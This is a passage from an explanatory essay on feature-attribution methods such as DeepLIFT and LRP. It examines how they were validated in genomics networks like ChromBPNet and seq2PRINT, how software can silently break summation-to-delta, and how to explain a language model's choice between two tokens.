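The first version of the network predicted total counts that had a correlation of about 0.70 with the measured counts in unseen regions, and its predicted profiles came close to the best agreement that the noise in the data allowed. The scores for the total count led to motifs of proteins known to open DNA. But many motifs from the profile scores matched no known protein and resembled the sequences that the enzyme Tn5 cuts most readily, so the network had partly learned the enzyme's cutting bias.

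To separate the two influences, Pampari and colleagues first trained a small network on closed regions, where the cuts mostly reflect the enzyme's preferences. They then froze it and trained a larger network alongside it to learn what remained. Whenever the small network's relevance scores contained a protein's motif, they removed more of the high-count regions from its training data and trained it again.

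After the correction, the Tn5 motifs disappeared from the profile scores for 30,000 regions. This alone is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the same tools had guided the training, but two other checks support it. Inserting the enzyme's preferred sequences into random DNA no longer affected the predictions. The profile scores from separate ATAC-seq and DNase-seq networks also became more similar, and the distance between them fell from 0.15 to 0.10, where 0 means identical. The two experiments use different enzymes, so scores that mainly reflected the enzymes should not have converged.

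### Does a successful experiment test the scores?

To compare the scores with protein binding, Pampari and colleagues used other networks trained directly on ChIP-seq data. For the protein CTCF in liver cancer cells, the two sets of motif scores had a correlation above 0.89. The ChIP-seq scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the overall openness of the region and 0.2 with the results of an established method based on gaps in the cutting pattern.

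This is good evidence that ChromBPNet's scores reflect binding strength, though it compares them with another network's scores rather than a direct measurement. Similar networks and scoring methods could share errors. For each pair of motif and protein, Pampari and colleagues also report the highest correlation among the available experiments, so the results look somewhat better than they would for a typical experiment.

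Many other laboratory results test only the network's predictions. In one example, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.76 across about 500 places in the genome where people differ by a single letter and in how open their DNA is. Researchers can make such predictions by running the network on both versions of the sequence, without computing relevance scores.

*Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* (Hu, Horlbeck and colleagues, 2025) offers both kinds of evidence. Its network, seq2PRINT, predicts footprints, the places where a bound protein shields DNA from the enzyme. In one experiment, which used no relevance scores, the researchers scrambled the CTCF motifs in the input and compared the change in predicted footprints with the change measured in cells that had lost CTCF. The correlation was 0.93 when they averaged over many sites,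 but the median for individual sites was 0.66.

In another analysis, Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict protein binding from the DeepLIFT scores within 100 letters of a motif, along with measures of how well the motif matched. They trained it on ChIP-seq data from two cell types and tested it on others. In the main benchmark, its highest-ranked sites were more often correct than those of earlier methods, including ChromBPNet's scores. The DeepLIFT scores therefore contain information about binding, but this result doesn't show that a simple threshold on them would work, because a trained classifier can correct for scores that are consistently too large or have the wrong sign. ChromBPNet's scores also appear to have been compared without a classifier trained on them, which may account for part of the difference.

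seq2PRINT's scores also led to new hypotheses. In blood stem cells from old mice, Hu and colleagues found increased activity at motifs that combine binding sites for two protein families, Ets and Runx. They then used AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, to model the proteins on these sequences. It placed them in contact in every arrangement found, and for one arrangement its structure closely matched one that other researchers had measured. This makes the motifs more plausible, but most of the support comes from a second model rather than from an experiment.

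The most striking laboratory success comes from Chen, Loubiere and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo*. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity, often only in certain tissues. The team trained networks on open DNA in mouse embryos and then on a few hundred tested enhancers for each tissue. They used these networks to design 15 new enhancers, five each for the heart, the limbs and the central nervous system. All 15 were active in the intended tissue of mouse embryos, which is impressive even though the two people who judged the embryos knew which enhancer each one carried. Four of the five heart enhancers and four of the five nervous-system enhancers were active only in the intended tissue. The limb enhancers were also weakly active in other tissues.

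The 15 working enhancers support the networks' predictions but don't test DeepLIFT. A program called Ledidi designed them by starting from random sequences and using the networks' gradients to change letters until the predictions were high enough. Chen and colleagues used DeepLIFT to show which motifs the networks relied on, and errors in those scores would not have changed the enhancers.

The scores fit existing knowledge. After the second stage of training, they stayed high or rose for motifs of proteins that direct development in each tissue, such as MEF2 in the heart. They fell for the motif of CTCF, a protein that is common in all tissues and mainly separates neighbouring regions of the genome. But agreement with known biology can't show whether the scores are accurate for an unfamiliar motif.

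A direct test would change the highlighted letters in one copy of an enhancer and an equally long low-scoring stretch in another, then compare their activity in embryos. If the scores describe the network well and the network describes the biology well, the first change should affect activity more. Pampari and colleagues cite two similar studies, in which other researchers mutated motifs in human cells and mouse embryos, and write that the results strongly support the motifs ChromBPNet selected and its estimates of their effects.

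### A patient's mutation and a patient's scan

The most directly medical use of ChromBPNet was to study a single mutation in a patient with a severe, undiagnosed disorder of brain development. The mutation changes an A to a G in DNA that is open in developing neurons, and the network predicted that this change would reduce openness by 40%. To find out why, Pampari and colleagues computed DeepLIFT scores for both versions. The G version had strongly negative scores at a new binding site for NR2F1, a protein that can switch genes off.

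They then tested both versions in mouse embryos. The mutation abolished the enhancer's activity in the forebrain, hindbrain and eyes, and reduced it in the midbrain. A second mutation nearby, which the network had predicted to be harmless, had no effect.

The experiment supports the prediction that the mutation weakens the enhancer. It doesn't show that NR2F1 is the cause, because any other cause of the same loss would have produced the same result. A researcher could test NR2F1's role by removing it or by changing a different letter to break the new site. It is also still unknown whether the mutation caused the patient's illness.

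A doctor reading a scan usually has no comparable experiment to check a map against. The nearest substitute is an expert's outline of the diseased area, and DeepLIFT's maps matched such outlines poorly in the chest X-ray comparison by Saporta and colleagues. On that evidence, DeepLIFT is not ready to mark the extent of disease for a doctor.

There is better support for using the scores to find faults while a network is still in development. In ChromBPNet, the scores revealed the influence of Tn5, which its developers could confirm with other data. A hospital's developers could check whether the scores highlight a scanner label or a medical device in an image, then cover it and see whether the diagnosis changes. Covering it can show whether the network relied on it, even if the map of scores is imprecise. A map with no suspicious regions doesn't rule out a fault, because the network may rely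 on something that the scores failed to mark.

### Which references researchers choose

The genomics studies differ in their reference inputs, and most say little about why:

| Study | Reference input | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pampari and colleagues | 20 shuffled copies | Shuffling keeps the frequencies of letter pairs; no reason for the number |
| Hu and colleagues | 20 shuffled copies | None |
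| Chen and colleagues | 100 shuffled copies | None |

In *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an all-zero reference input, "as suggested by relevant literature". In *UniChrom*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict which distant parts of the genome touch each other, and use a different reference for each kind of input. For DNA, they shuffle the sequence, which they say preserves its general composition while breaking up motifs. For measurements such as chemical marks on the proteins around the DNA, they use 2,000 random examples from the training data.

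Using 100 shuffles instead of 20 affects the precision of the scores more than their meaning. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If a letter's score typically varies by 0.1 from one shuffle to the next, the average is uncertain by about 0.022 with 20 shuffles and 0.010 with 100. A strong motif would stand out either way, but a weak one near the threshold might be selected in one run and missed in the next. Repeating the calculation with 20 new shuffles would show whether this happens.

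With an all-zero reference, the scores also include the effect of having any letter at all, because real DNA has exactly one letter at every position and the all-zero input has none. Suppose a network adds 1.2 to its output for an A at some position and 0.2 for any other letter. All four letters get positive scores with the all-zero reference. If the reference is instead an equal mixture of the four letters, A scores 0.75 and each of the others scores −0.25.

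Zhang and colleagues found that motifs built by TF-MoDISco from DeepLIFT scores matched known motifs less well than those from a simpler method, which takes patterns directly from the network's first layer. Their network predicts the strength of protein binding at every letter, and they used the highest predicted value as the target output for DeepLIFT. They suspect that TF-MoDISco had too few sequences. The zero reference could also be a cause. So could using the maximum as the target, because its position can differ between the input and the reference. The comparison doesn't test these explanations separately.

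### How software can break summation-to-delta

Even with a suitable reference, the software can compute the scores incorrectly without reporting an error. DeepLIFT has to replace the derivatives of nonlinear layers, and most programs find these layers by looking up each layer's type in a built-in list. If a nonlinear layer isn't on the list, the program uses its ordinary derivative, as if the layer were linear.

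The toy network for detecting a vertical bar shows the result. With a black reference, the ReLU's correct multiplier is 0.8, and the pixel scores add up to 4, the change in the output. If the program fails to recognise the ReLU, it uses the derivative, which is 1. The scores become 2, 3, 1 and −1, which add up to 5. The difference between the two totals is the convergence delta:

$$\delta = \sum_i C_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big).$$

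Here it is 1, while a correct calculation would give zero apart from rounding error.

tangermeme's documentation lists five ways in which a programmer can cause this problem:

- writing a new nonlinear layer and not adding it to the list
- using a standard layer that the list lacks, for example because it is newer than the software
- using the same activation layer more than once in a network
- creating a layer during the forward run instead of when the network is set up
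- calling a function such as the exponential directly, outside any layer

Its GATA2 tutorial demonstrates the first mistake. Like ChromBPNet, the tutorial's network predicts a total count and a profile. The count caused no trouble, but to explain the profile, the tutorial multiplies each position's logit by its predicted probability and sums the results. This nonlinear step was not on tangermeme's or Captum's list. For 20 shuffled references, the convergence deltas were between 0.66 and 1.40. tangermeme issued a warning, but Captum returned the same faulty scores without one. Once the step was added to the list, every delta was below one millionth.

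The faulty scores looked convincing. In a random sequence containing a strong GATA2 motif, the motif stood out before and after the correction, although its scores were lower afterwards. When the motif was weaker, the faulty scores still highlighted it, but the corrected scores did not. The predicted profile showed hardly any sign of binding at the weaker motif, so the faulty scores would have led a reader to infer a binding site that the network barely responded to.

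Rounding also produces small deltas, especially on graphics processors, where they reached about 0.0001 in the tutorial. According to tangermeme, deltas regularly above 0.01 suggest a missing layer, while rounding errors usually stay below 0.001. A user can tell the two apart by repeating the calculation at higher precision, which nearly eliminates rounding errors but doesn't change the effect of a missing layer. The size of the change in output matters too, since a delta of 0.01 would be serious if the output had changed by only 0.02.

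The check covers only the total of the scores, so it can't detect a questionable split between positions. In the corrected profile calculation, the program divides the change in each position's result by the change in that position's logit. But the softmax makes every probability depend on all 1,000 logits, so one position's result can fall because another position's logit rose. The program still assigns the change to the position whose result fell, and the scores still add up correctly.

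Schreiber writes in the tutorial that such silent errors have almost certainly affected users' results in the past, but does not estimate how many. Hu and colleagues avoided one source of error by adapting their DeepLIFT code to the special nonlinear functions in seq2PRINT. Readers cannot tell from a picture of a motif whether such errors affected it, so it would help if authors reported the largest convergence delta along with the reference.

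### Explaining a word

Like ChromBPNet's profile, a language model has many outputs, so the user has to choose what to explain. At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands. To explain why the model wrote a particular token, a user of AttnLRP or a similar method starts from that token's logit and passes relevance back to the input. Each input token is represented by a vector, so the user adds up the relevance of the vector's entries to get one score per token.

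A word's logit alone often answers the wrong question. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a user may want to know why the model chose "are" rather than "is". Many tokens raise both logits because they make any verb likely. The target can instead be the difference between the two logits, as in the test that turned an 8 into a 3. LRP divides relevance in proportions that the forward run has already fixed, so the scores for the difference are simply

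$$R_i(\text{are} - \text{is}) = R_i(\text{are}) - R_i(\text{is}).$$

These invented scores show the effect:

| Input | "are" | "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| keys | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| to the | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| cabinet | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

With a threshold of 1, the scores for "are" select both "keys" and "cabinet". The scores for the difference select only "keys" and show that "cabinet" favoured the wrong verb.

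The same subtraction can help explain a mistake. If the model had written "is", the user could subtract the logit of "are" from that of "is" and look for the tokens with the highest scores. This requires knowing what the model should have written. It works best at the first token where the wrong and right answers differ. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so at later tokens much of the relevance may fall on the model's own words rather than on the user's text.

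Such an explanation is far easier to test than an enhancer. The user can change "keys" to "key", run the model again and see whether the difference between the logits changes sign. Being able to test explanations matters because the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is unsettled, as You and colleagues showed in their tests on film reviews.

Neither the scores nor the edited prompt can show that an answer is true. If a model misreads a sentence in a document and states something false, that sentence may correctly receive the highest score, because the error came from it. A user who wants to catch invented statements still has to check whether the highlighted sentence supports the answer.
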